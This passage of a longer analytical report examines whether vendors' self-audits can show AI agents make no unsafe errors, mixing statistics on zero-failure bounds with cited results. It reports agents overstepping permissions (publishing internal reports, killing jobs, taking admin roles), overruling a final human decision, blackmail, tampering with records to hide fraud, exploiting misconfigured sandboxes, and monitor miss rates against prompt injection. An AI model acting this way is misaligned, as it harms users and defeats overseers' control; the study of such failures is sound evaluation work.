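# Can a Company's Own Audit Show That Its AI Agent Makes No Unsafe Errors?

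## What a claimed zero error rate says

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to do things such as run commands on a computer, change files, send messages or operate a web browser, sometimes for hours with nobody watching each step. Companies sell agents for programming, office work and industrial maintenance, and many publish figures on how safely their agents behave. Some of these figures are zero, which means the company reports finding nothing unsafe when it reviewed a body of the agent's work or attacked the agent in a test.

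An unsafe action is any action that the written definition behind the claimed error rate counts as harmful or unauthorised. Such actions often arise during ordinary work. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an agent for programmers. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that a safeguard stopped inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. During a long session, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (running units of software on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

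### Who does the checking

An internal audit of an agent is a review that the developer or vendor designs, runs and reports itself. The phrase also has an older sense in corporate governance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a standing function inside an AI company that oversees the company's gravest risks, and treats external evaluation separately. In both senses, the auditors and the people they audit work for the same company.

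In a commissioned evaluation, the vendor chooses and pays an outside evaluator. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded while the agent's safeguard was on. Trajectory Labs kept its attack scenarios from Anthropic, so the company could not tune the product to them. However, Anthropic chose the evaluator and published the result in the product announcement.

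In external verification, a body that the vendor does not control checks the vendor's claim against evidence that the body selects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and evaluation more loosely as any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation behind it. It reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous work by third parties with deep access to a company's non-public information, so a vendor's review of its own agent would not qualify.

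Brundage and colleagues begin their argument for outside auditors with a trade-off between knowledge and credibility. A developer can see everything about its own system, but it must judge whether that system is too risky to release while racing for capability and market position. Outsiders may be free of that conflict of interest, but they usually lack the access. Brundage and colleagues think third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given that approach's record in other industries. This is a reason for caution about a self-reported zero error rate, but it is not evidence that any particular one is wrong.

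### Three published zeros

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, has a perfect score on a blackmail test, meaning that the models never resort to blackmail in it. The test places a model in a fictional ethical dilemma, such as an impending shutdown, in which blackmail would serve its goals. Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Anthropic built the test, ran it and reported the outcome.

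An earlier safety document for the same model, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, describes an "almost perfect" rate of desirable behaviour on the test suite, with a handful of edge cases in which the model behaved badly and may have misunderstood the scenario. Anthropic held back the full results because the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and the company did not trust good scores in that situation as evidence of safety. The two accounts may differ because the suite in the system card had three families of scenarios (blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes), while the later statement explains "perfect" only as the absence of blackmail.

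The security vendor VectorCertain sells SecureAgent, a safeguard that decides whether an agent's proposed action may run. Its press release *AI Security Breakthrough* (2026) reports a test of 1,000 scenarios in which agents tried to copy themselves, recruit other agents or spread across networks. SecureAgent blocked all 837 attacks and wrongly blocked 5 of the 163 harmless scenarios. This too is an internal audit, although the release calls the result independently validated. The release attributes the figures to "VectorCertain Internal", and the frameworks it lists as validation include the company's own 1,000-scenario test and a textbook formula for confidence intervals. VectorCertain says in a separate announcement that it generated the scenarios itself and that the system was not exposed to them during development.

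Ultimo (2026), a vendor of maintenance software, makes a vaguer claim. Its agent reads work orders and shift logs at factories and suggests safety measures to the staff. The company reports that the agent did not miss a single recommended safety action across a "controlled trial group" of manufacturers. Ultimo does not state the number of sites or actions or the length of the trial, and it does not explain who decided which actions the agent should have recommended. If the list came from the agent's own output, the agent could not have missed anything on it. A customer in the same announcement adds that no measure has "missed the mark", but this concerns only the suggestions the agent made, so it does not show whether the agent overlooked any hazards.

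### Per action, per session, per dangerous action

In these claims, Anthropic counted what a model did, VectorCertain counted what a safeguard let through, and Ultimo counted omissions. Of the different quantities that vendors call an agent's error rate, three are especially easy to confuse.

The per-action error rate is the number of unsafe actions divided by all the actions the agent takes. Those actions are numerous and mostly trivial, so the rate is nearly always tiny. The share of sessions, or whole pieces of work, that contain at least one unsafe action is closer to what a customer experiences. If each action has the same independent chance *p* of being unsafe, a session of *k* actions contains at least one unsafe action with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at one in 10,000 and 100 actions per session, that probability is about 1%, so an agent whose actions are 99.99% safe can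 still act unsafely in about one session in a hundred.

A safeguard's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it fails to stop, so it describes the safeguard rather than the agent. Multiplying it by how often the agent attempts something dangerous gives the share of all actions that are dangerous and go ahead. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the safeguard misses a tenth of those, one action in 100,000 is dangerous and goes ahead. Even a weak safeguard can go a month without a miss if the agent attempts nothing dangerous.

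Anthropic's announcement about Claude Code reports two of these quantities. In a controlled study, researchers showed each of 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in place of one permission prompt, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), so it missed 11%. Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The share among all sessions is presumably far lower, but the announcement does not give it.

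OpenAI's figures for a similar safeguard show how much a rate can change while the system stays the same. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can touch, and it needs approval for any action that crosses that boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes handing that approval to a second AI agent. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

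Seven denials are about 1% of the reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. These percentages measure how often the reviewer denied an action, not how often the agent made an unsafe error, because a reviewer can deny safe actions and approve unsafe ones. The reviewer also did not check the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model could do harm there without Auto-review detecting it.

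The company measured safety on synthetic cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous situations. Its headline result for prompt injection is a recall of 99.3%, meaning that the reviewer correctly denied 99.3% of the dangerous cases. That figure combines three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code remotely, stealing secrets and uploading data to outside servers. In a footnote, the company reports that recall falls to 90.2% across all attack categories, which include destructive deletions and tampering with data. Including the additional categories raises the same reviewer's miss rate fourteenfold, from 0.7% to 9.8%.

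| Count | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for user input | 10,000 actions | 0.03% |
| Denials | 10,000 actions | 0.07% |
| Denials | 720 reviewed actions | 0.97% |
| Misses | Synthetic prompt injections, three attack categories | 0.7% |
| Misses | Synthetic prompt injections, all attack categories | 9.8% |
| Misses | Synthetic cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |

Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer let most of the missed cases through because they were not serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed. This is plausible, since the loss of a scratch file and the theft of a password can both count as successful attacks, and a reviewer that treated them alike would be a nuisance. But the explanation narrows the claim from catching nearly all attacks to catching nearly all attacks that OpenAI considers serious. Seriousness also appears to have been judged after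 the misses, and the footnote qualifies the explanation with "primarily" and "often", so it does not cover an unknown number of them.

Their result of 96.1% on the MonitoringBench benchmark uses yet another unit, the whole run. The reviewer gets credit for a run if it would have rejected any action in it, so a reviewer that let four harmful steps pass and stopped the fifth would score a success.

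### From "we found none" to "the agent is safe"

Take an invented vendor whose agent handles files, email and customer records for businesses. Its staff pick 3,000 sessions, ten from each of 300 customers, read through them all and find no unsafe action. The vendor announces an unsafe-action rate of zero and concludes that the agent is safe. What the staff have observed is only that they found nothing in those 3,000 sessions. The conclusion needs five further premises:

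1. The definition of an unsafe action covers the harms that matter.
2. The staff examined enough independent cases for a rare problem to turn up.
3. They would have recognised an unsafe action if they had come across one.
4. The sessions they examined resemble the agent's real use.
5. The vendor would have reported the result had it been bad.

If any premise on the list is false, the inference fails, and the reported zero doesn't show which premise is false. Inattentive reviewers can report zero errors whatever material they review, and a vendor can get the same result by running five audits and publishing the cleanest.

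A larger sample strengthens only the premise about numbers. If the 3,000 sessions are independent and none contained an error, the rule of three (divide 3 by the number of trials) gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate of about one session in a thousand. Three million clean sessions would lower that bound to about one in a million, but the audit would still miss any harm that its definition of an unsafe error leaves out.

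An error rate of zero stays zero whatever the denominator, so a reader can't tell from the rate which denominator was used. With seven denials, by contrast, the rate visibly changes when the denominator goes from 720 to 10,000. If the sessions average 40 actions each, the vendor can truthfully report no unsafe action in 120,000, and the same shortcut then gives a bound of one unsafe action in 40,000. That sounds forty times better, but nobody has checked anything more, and at 40 actions per session the bound is still one session in a thousand.

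### Whether the definition covers what matters

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for bad behaviour in frontier models outside the old blackmail test. In one simulation, the model is a research agent in a fictional AI laboratory. The team has queued a training run that the agent has already objected to on ethical grounds, and the project lead has told it that the decision is final. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times per model, and a second AI model classified the outcomes. It counted a run as covert sabotage if the agent secretly changed the work while presenting it as legitimate, and as a disclosed unilateral intervention if the agent blocked or altered the work without authorisation but told the team.

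The five Claude models newer than Haiku 4.5 carried out no covert sabotage in their 100 runs. They did make 39 disclosed interventions, ranging from 2 in 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 in 20 for Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor using these transcripts would publish an error rate of zero if they defined an unsafe action as a deceptive one, but 39% if they defined it as an unauthorised one.

People can reasonably disagree about which definition is right. Some operators might prefer an agent that halts a doubtful experiment and says so, but it has still overruled the people in charge of the work. An operator who bought the agent because of a claimed zero error rate would probably want to know that. The same researchers' fraud scenario leaves less room for argument. A founder closing a start-up asks the agent on his laptop to help tidy away a suspicious payment to himself. Claude Opus 4.6 altered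 or created company records that could hide the evidence in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.7 in 3, Opus 4.5 in 2, Opus 4.8 in 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. This behavior is clearly unsafe, but it would not affect a blackmail score because it is not blackmail.

These rates are not typical, because Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and tuned the scenarios partly against Opus 4.5. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank models. These limits hardly matter for the premise about definitions, because a few clear cases are enough to show that serious misbehaviour exists outside the definition.

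*Teaching Claude Why* (2026), the longer technical version of Anthropic's May post, by its researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, discloses that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on artificial dilemmas resembling the blackmail test. This training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training, the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. In experiments on an older model, training directly on such dilemmas lowered the test score without improving the results of a broader audit that the researchers had kept separate. They call the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The zeros of later models deserve more weight because those models never trained on the lookalike dilemmas. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues describe the 0% for Opus 4.5 as a result on the current tests, not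 a guarantee beyond them. Anthropic concedes that its auditing cannot yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose catastrophic action on its own.

A perfect score shows only that a model handled the cases in that test, so the choice of test cases can act as an unwritten definition of an unsafe error. The system card for Haiku 4.5 reports that the model refused 100% of the malicious coding requests in one test. It refused 69.39% in a revised test of malicious requests to Claude Code, which Anthropic had widened to cover more harmful topics. Both figures are for the model without additional safeguards, and the second rose to 99.17% with the newest safeguards in place. Claude Haiku 3.5, an older model, scored almost the same on the two tests, with 100% and 70%.

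A definition of an error can also exclude closely related behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated search through transcripts of the company's recent internal evaluations for sandbox escapes, which it defines as cases where a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems it should be walled off from. Anthropic found none among the evaluations that ran inside its sandbox tooling. It did find sandboxes that people had set up wrongly, and models that used the mistakes, though without compromising any outside system. Anthropic reported both findings. If it had published only the count of escapes, the zero would have been accurate, but readers would not have learned about the setup mistakes or the models' use of them.

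Severity thresholds have the same effect, but more gradually. Anthropic graded the flagged Claude Code sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. An easily reversible change in the user's own workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The figures of 2.4% and 6.3% count only harm that scored 7 or above. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that the company could exclude harm the user had ordered. Both scales are sensible, but the reported rate depends on where the company sets the cutoff on each, and a high enough severity threshold will produce a rate of zero for any sample of sessions.

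There is still a good case for narrow definitions. Two reviewers will agree more often on whether an agent deleted a database than on whether it "overstepped", and a count that depends on each reviewer's judgment cannot be compared from one quarter to the next. But the claim has to stay as narrow as the count. It is well supported that recent Claude models committed no blackmail in this test, but it would be false to say that they show no misaligned behaviour.

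Suppose the vendor with 3,000 clean sessions defined an unsafe action as deleting customer data or disclosing it to outsiders. An attempt like Claude's to put an internal report on a public site would count if the report held customer data. Taking a role with full administrative control would not count, because no customer data would be deleted or disclosed. Killing other people's running jobs would not count either. The 3,000 sessions could contain dozens of such actions, and the vendor could still report zero errors. Its staff could check for them by rereading the same sessions under a wider definition and counting the unsafe actions at each level of severity.

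## How many cases a zero result needs behind it

The vendor with 3,000 clean sessions could have an agent that never acts unsafely, or one that acts unsafely once in 10,000 sessions. The 1-in-10,000 agent would get through an audit of this size without an error about three times in four, so a clean result can't distinguish between the two. It can rule out agents with much higher error rates, and the more independent sessions the audit includes, the lower the rate it can rule out.

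### The rule of three

Suppose that every session has the same independent probability *p* of containing an unsafe action. All *n* sessions are then clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls as *p* rises. By convention, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 3,000 sessions this gives 0.0998%. The shortcut of 3/*n* comes from taking natural logarithms of both sides, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is close to 3/*n*.

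James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this rule of three for doctors in a 1983 article, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Surgeons face the vendor's problem when an operation has not yet gone badly wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised them to apply the rule whenever they read of a zero complication rate in a sample of more than 30 patients. In smaller samples the rule gives a figure that is slightly too high, such as 15% for 20 trials when the exact answer is 13.9%.

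The 95% confidence level means that if the agent's true rate were above the bound, an audit of this size would find at least one unsafe session more than 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. That probability also depends on what one had reason to believe about the agent before the audit.

The bound also depends on the chosen confidence level. At 99%, the 3 in the shortcut becomes 4.6, and the vendor's bound rises to 0.15%. At 50%, the bound falls to 0.023%. According to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. A vendor that publishes a bound without its confidence level leaves out a choice that can change the result more than sixfold.

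The same arithmetic applies to the published zeros. If the 720 prompt injections that failed against Claude Code were independent attempts, the success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 0.42%. VectorCertain's 837 blocked attacks are compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.36%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tampered with no records in 20 runs of the fraud scenario, but its tampering rate there could still be as high as nearly 14%.

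### When the audit finds one or two failures

The method also works when an audit finds failures. With *k* failures in *n* trials, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. For a single failure, the equation is (1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = 0.05. This is called the exact binomial or Clopper-Pearson bound. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test control software that a buyer can operate but not inspect, and rejects the more familiar margin-of-error formulas because they are unreliable for rates close to zero. With no failures, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean the audit had measured the rate perfectly.

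The table shows how many independent trials it takes to support each bound at 95% confidence.

| Upper bound | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

One failure raises the required number of cases by almost 60%, and two failures more than double it. If the vendor's staff had found one unsafe session among the 3,000, the bound would have been 0.16% instead of 0.10%. The commercial difference between finding no unsafe sessions and finding one is probably much larger than that.

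These numbers hold only if the vendor fixes the sample size before testing. If a vendor plans 2,995 sessions but would extend the audit to 4,742 after finding one failure, in the hope of finding no more, an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has two chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) estimates the failure rates of conventional programs with intervals that stay valid whenever testing stops. The ordinary exact bound does not, so a reader needs to know whether the vendor chose the number of sessions before or after seeing results.

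### How often a flawed agent passes

If customers run the vendor's agent a million times a day, a bound of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 sessions with an unsafe action every day, or 365,000 a year. The actual number may be much lower, or zero, but the audit doesn't rule out a number that high.

The calculation can also run in reverse, from an assumed true error rate *p* to the probability that an agent with that rate would pass. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this the probability of false certification. (A red team attacks a system to find its failings.) For *n* independent trials, it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The vendor's 3,000 sessions give the following probabilities.

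| True rate | Unsafe sessions per day | Chance that the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | Less than one in a trillion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 22% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 74% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 97% |

The audit would almost never pass an agent that acts unsafely in one session in a hundred, but a heavily used agent with a much lower error rate could act unsafely a hundred times a day and still usually pass.

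Public tests of AI models are smaller than this. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred has a 0.5% chance of giving none on a test of that size, while a model that does so once in a thousand has a 59% chance. On the largest of the paper's eight test suites, which has 2,100 prompts, the second model would still have a 12% chance. Kaur assumed these error rates, rather than measuring them in a particular model, to show what each sample size can detect.

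Claims of improvement need even more data. Kaur finds that a vendor would need about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new agent is twice as safe as the old one, with an error rate of 0.5% instead of 1%. But 299 prompts with no unsafe errors are enough to put an upper bound of 1% on one version's rate. A clean result for the new agent therefore doesn't establish that it is safer than the old one, unless the old one had a high error rate or was also tested on many prompts.

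### How far a clean result should move belief

The chance that an agent which passed is unsafe depends on both the false-certification probability and the share of such agents that are unsafe to begin with. A false-certification probability of 5% therefore doesn't mean that an agent which passed has a 5% chance of being unsafe. For example, if all agents of this kind have a true rate of 0.1%, so do all those that pass.

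The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence separately from the starting belief. It is the probability of the result if the error rate is elevated, divided by its probability if the rate is acceptable. For a clean run of *n* independent trials, with an elevated rate *p*ᵤ and an acceptable rate *p*ₛ, the ratio is [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*. Multiplying the earlier odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds to a tenth and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

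An audit of 3,000 sessions with no harm gives overwhelming evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. Suppose a customer initially thinks the vendor's agent is equally likely to cause harm in 1% or 0.5% of sessions. After the audit, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of more than three million. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall by a factor of 4.5, and the customer's probability for the higher rate drops from 50% to 18%. If they are 0.01% and 0.005%, that probability drops only from 50% to 46%.

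This is Kaur's central finding, and Kaur uses it to correct two opposite errors. Companies cite clean results as evidence about catastrophes, though their tests are orders of magnitude too small to provide it. Some critics conclude that safety tests are close to worthless, though a few hundred prompts can support strong claims about frequent harms.

Most of Kaur's examples compare a given rate with half that rate, since safety reports often claim reductions of this size. In this comparison, 3,000 clean sessions cut the odds of a 0.1% rate by a factor of 4.5, whereas they cut them by a factor of 20 if the alternative is perfect safety. For a 0.01% rate, the factor is only 1.35 even against perfect safety, so the evidence about rare harms is weak under either comparison.

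Kaur also compares a clean result with a test that turns up exactly one harmful output. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result provides 3.8 bits of evidence and a single harmful output provides 2.8, which Kaur reports as 1.4 times the evidence. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. The ratio therefore doesn't show that a clean result could outweigh a failure that favoured the higher rate.

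At lower rates, a single harm is evidence of danger. If the elevated rate is 0.01%, one harm in 520 prompts is about 26 times as strong as evidence of danger as a clean result is as evidence of safety. The two are equally strong at a rate of about 0.13%, and this crossover rate is inversely proportional to the size of the test. For the vendor's 3,000 sessions, it is about one in 4,300.

A reproducible failure also shows that the agent is capable of the harm, such as deleting a customer's database. Clean runs can't rule that out, and if the fault is rare enough, even thousands of clean sessions are only weak evidence that the agent doesn't have it.

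### How low the rate has to be

The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm an unsafe action does. A customer might tolerate 1,000 unsafe actions a day across a million sessions if each one misfiled a document that takes a minute to restore, but even one a day would be too many if it published medical records.

Kaur uses this judgment to calculate how much evidence is needed. Let *L* be the loss from releasing an unsafe agent divided by the loss from delaying an acceptable one, and let *O* be the odds of elevated risk before the test. Release has the lower expected loss once the odds have fallen to 1/*L* or less, so the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(*L* × *O*). A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds needs a clean result that cuts the odds by a factor of at least 100. The table gives Kaur's sample sizes for distinguishing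 each rate from half that rate.

| Required cut in the odds | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

For a rate of 0.1%, the vendor's 3,000 sessions cut the odds by a factor of only 4.5, which is far from enough for this regulator. A buyer with the same costs who already put the odds at 1 to 25 would need a cut by a factor of only 4, and could accept the agent on the same audit. Both would be reasoning correctly, because they had reason to believe different things about the agent before the audit.

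Such prior beliefs need a basis, such as the record of similar agents or knowledge of how the vendor restricts this one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper from 2002, shows why claiming complete ignorance doesn't avoid the problem: different mathematical versions of ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when nothing has gone wrong yet. The uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 3,000 clean sessions, it gives an expected rate of 1 in 3,002. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives 1 in 6,002. At a million sessions a day, the same data therefore gives 333 expected unsafe sessions under the uniform prior and 167 under Jeffreys'.

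According to the same paper, using the 95% bound as a cautious estimate may lead to worse decisions later. Suppose a customer is choosing between the vendor's agent and an older product whose error rate is known from years of use to be 0.05%. If the customer treats the new agent's upper bound of 0.1% as its actual rate, the older product looks twice as safe. But the new agent's expected rate under the uniform prior is 0.033%, which would make it the better choice. An upper bound is suitable for reporting which error rates an audit has excluded, but not for comparing products that have been tested to different degrees.

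### The limit on testing for very low rates

The required number of trials grows in inverse proportion to the rate, so testing becomes impossible in practice when the rate is low enough. Kaur calculates this limit by assuming that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the true rate is the elevated one rather than half of it. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, because the rates are mostly unknown.

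Engineers reached the same limit decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a civil aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini recalled in 2011 that requirements at this level had prompted the paper. They objected that nobody could demonstrate this level for complex software, but they did not consider the number itself absurd. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it amounts to roughly a one in ten chance of any such failure.

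The argument starts with software that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of observation first, which is about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, the vendor's 3,000 clean sessions give an even chance that the next 3,000 will be clean. At a million sessions a day, customers run 3,000 sessions in just over four minutes.

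Strong prior belief can close the gap, but then the conclusion rests almost entirely on that belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million hours before testing begins. Classical methods usually agree with their Bayesian result to within a factor of ten, so the conclusion does not depend on the choice of statistics.

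*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) bases its argument on how long testing would take. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. That is over a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. The equipment was so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

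AI agents are much easier to copy, and a large vendor could run millions of test sessions in parallel. Judging the sessions is harder than running them. Butler and Finelli noted that checking whether a program's answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. If a staff member needs ten minutes to read a session, 3,000 sessions take 500 hours. The three million needed for a bound of one in a million would take 500,000 hours, or around 250 working years. A second AI system could read the sessions instead, but the result would then depend on whether that system recognises unsafe actions.

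Finding and fixing faults improves a system but doesn't remove the limit. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of one experimental program and estimated that finding the last fault keeping it from the aviation target would take about 340,000 years. Every repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean run before the repair is weaker evidence about the repaired program.

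Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The rule of three gives the same figure, with miles in place of sessions. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

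*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, recommends statistical testing for software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Supporting a lower rate with fewer tests

A vendor can sometimes use other knowledge to justify a smaller upper limit on the rate of unsafe errors than its number of trials alone would support. That limit then depends on whether the knowledge is correct.

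One option is to prove that part of the system cannot fail and test only the rest. Ray and Thakkar illustrate this with a small monitoring program that mostly receives low numbers. An automated solver proves that the program behaves correctly for every input below 50, which covers 99.43% of its traffic. Any fault can therefore affect at most 0.57% of inputs. Sampling only from that remainder makes each test about 176 times as informative as a test drawn from all traffic.

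The vendor could do something similar with permissions. Suppose that in 95% of sessions the agent has no permission to delete anything and no channel to the outside, which rules out both harms in the vendor's definition. If the staff draw all 3,000 sessions from the other 5% and find nothing, the bound is 0.1% within that group and 0.005% overall. The maximum number of unsafe sessions per day falls from 1,000 to 50.

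This assumes that the restrictions work as designed and that the vendor knows how large each group is. Ray and Thakkar's method also requires a known distribution of inputs, and their tool handles conventional deterministic programs, so a vendor could more plausibly apply it to the code that enforces an agent's permissions than to the AI model. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, so even a correct proof has limits. A proof about how permissions are supposed to work would not apply if someone configured them wrongly, as happened with the sandboxes Anthropic found.

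Testers can also use importance sampling, which means drawing risky cases more often than they occur in real use and giving each one proportionally less weight when calculating the overall failure rate. Testers then need far fewer cases to estimate that rate if some failures turn up, but if none do, the benefit depends on an assumption about the cases they sampled less often.

Suppose 1% of the vendor's sessions involve bulk changes to customer data, and the staff read 1,500 of these and 1,500 ordinary ones and find no unsafe errors. The upper bound on the error rate is then 0.2% within each group. The overall bound is also about 0.2%, twice as high as for 3,000 sessions drawn at random, because ordinary sessions make up 99% of use and only half of the sample. Reading more of the risky sessions has therefore weakened the general claim. If the vendor could show that ordinary sessions are at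 least a hundred times safer than bulk changes, the overall bound would fall to about 0.004%. But the 1,500 ordinary sessions are not enough to show this, and almost all of the improvement depends on it.

A harder test can be more efficient in another way. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much between error rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Kaur's percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. A tester would need a model known to be unsafe to measure the first, and some way to estimate the second. If the attack succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence that a model is acceptable. The test also does not measure how often ordinary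 sessions go wrong, only which of the two kinds a model is likely to be.

Vendors can also measure an agent's rate of dangerous attempts and its safeguard's miss rate separately and multiply the two, which takes far fewer trials than measuring the combined rate directly. This works only if the measured miss rate holds for the dangerous actions the agent actually attempts. Littlewood and Strigini report that when several teams wrote the same program, the versions did not fail independently, as engineers had hoped they would, partly because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for another. An unusual command that confuses an agent may confuse its safeguard too, particularly if both use similar AI models.

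Finally, a vendor can release the agent gradually and count monitored sessions as further test cases. At 10,000 sessions a day, an agent at the audit's upper bound would act unsafely about ten times daily. Three days without an unsafe action would lower the bound to 0.01%, and the vendor could then admit more customers. The early customers bear the risk during those days. The new bound is valid only if the monitoring catches unsafe actions and later customers use the agent much as the early ones did.

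Self-driving cars show how much evidence can accumulate this way. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026 and 271.3 million by June, according to its later figures. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because theirs requires miles without a death and Waymo's safety page combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 47 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes instead of an expected 50.

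Waymo can make a statistically strong comparison on serious-injury crashes because they are much more common than deaths. An agent vendor could similarly get useful numbers far sooner by counting lesser incidents, such as attempts to use an account without permission, but it would have to assume that the agent's worst errors become rarer as its minor ones do. Waymo's record also comes from a limited set of conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped beforehand.

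Customers' use of a product is evidence only about the version they used. A vendor that replaces the underlying model every few months must either start a new count each time or argue that the new version is similar enough for the old one's record to apply. Littlewood and Strigini looked for a convincing measure of similarity between software products to support such an argument, and found that none existed.

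## When many trials count as few

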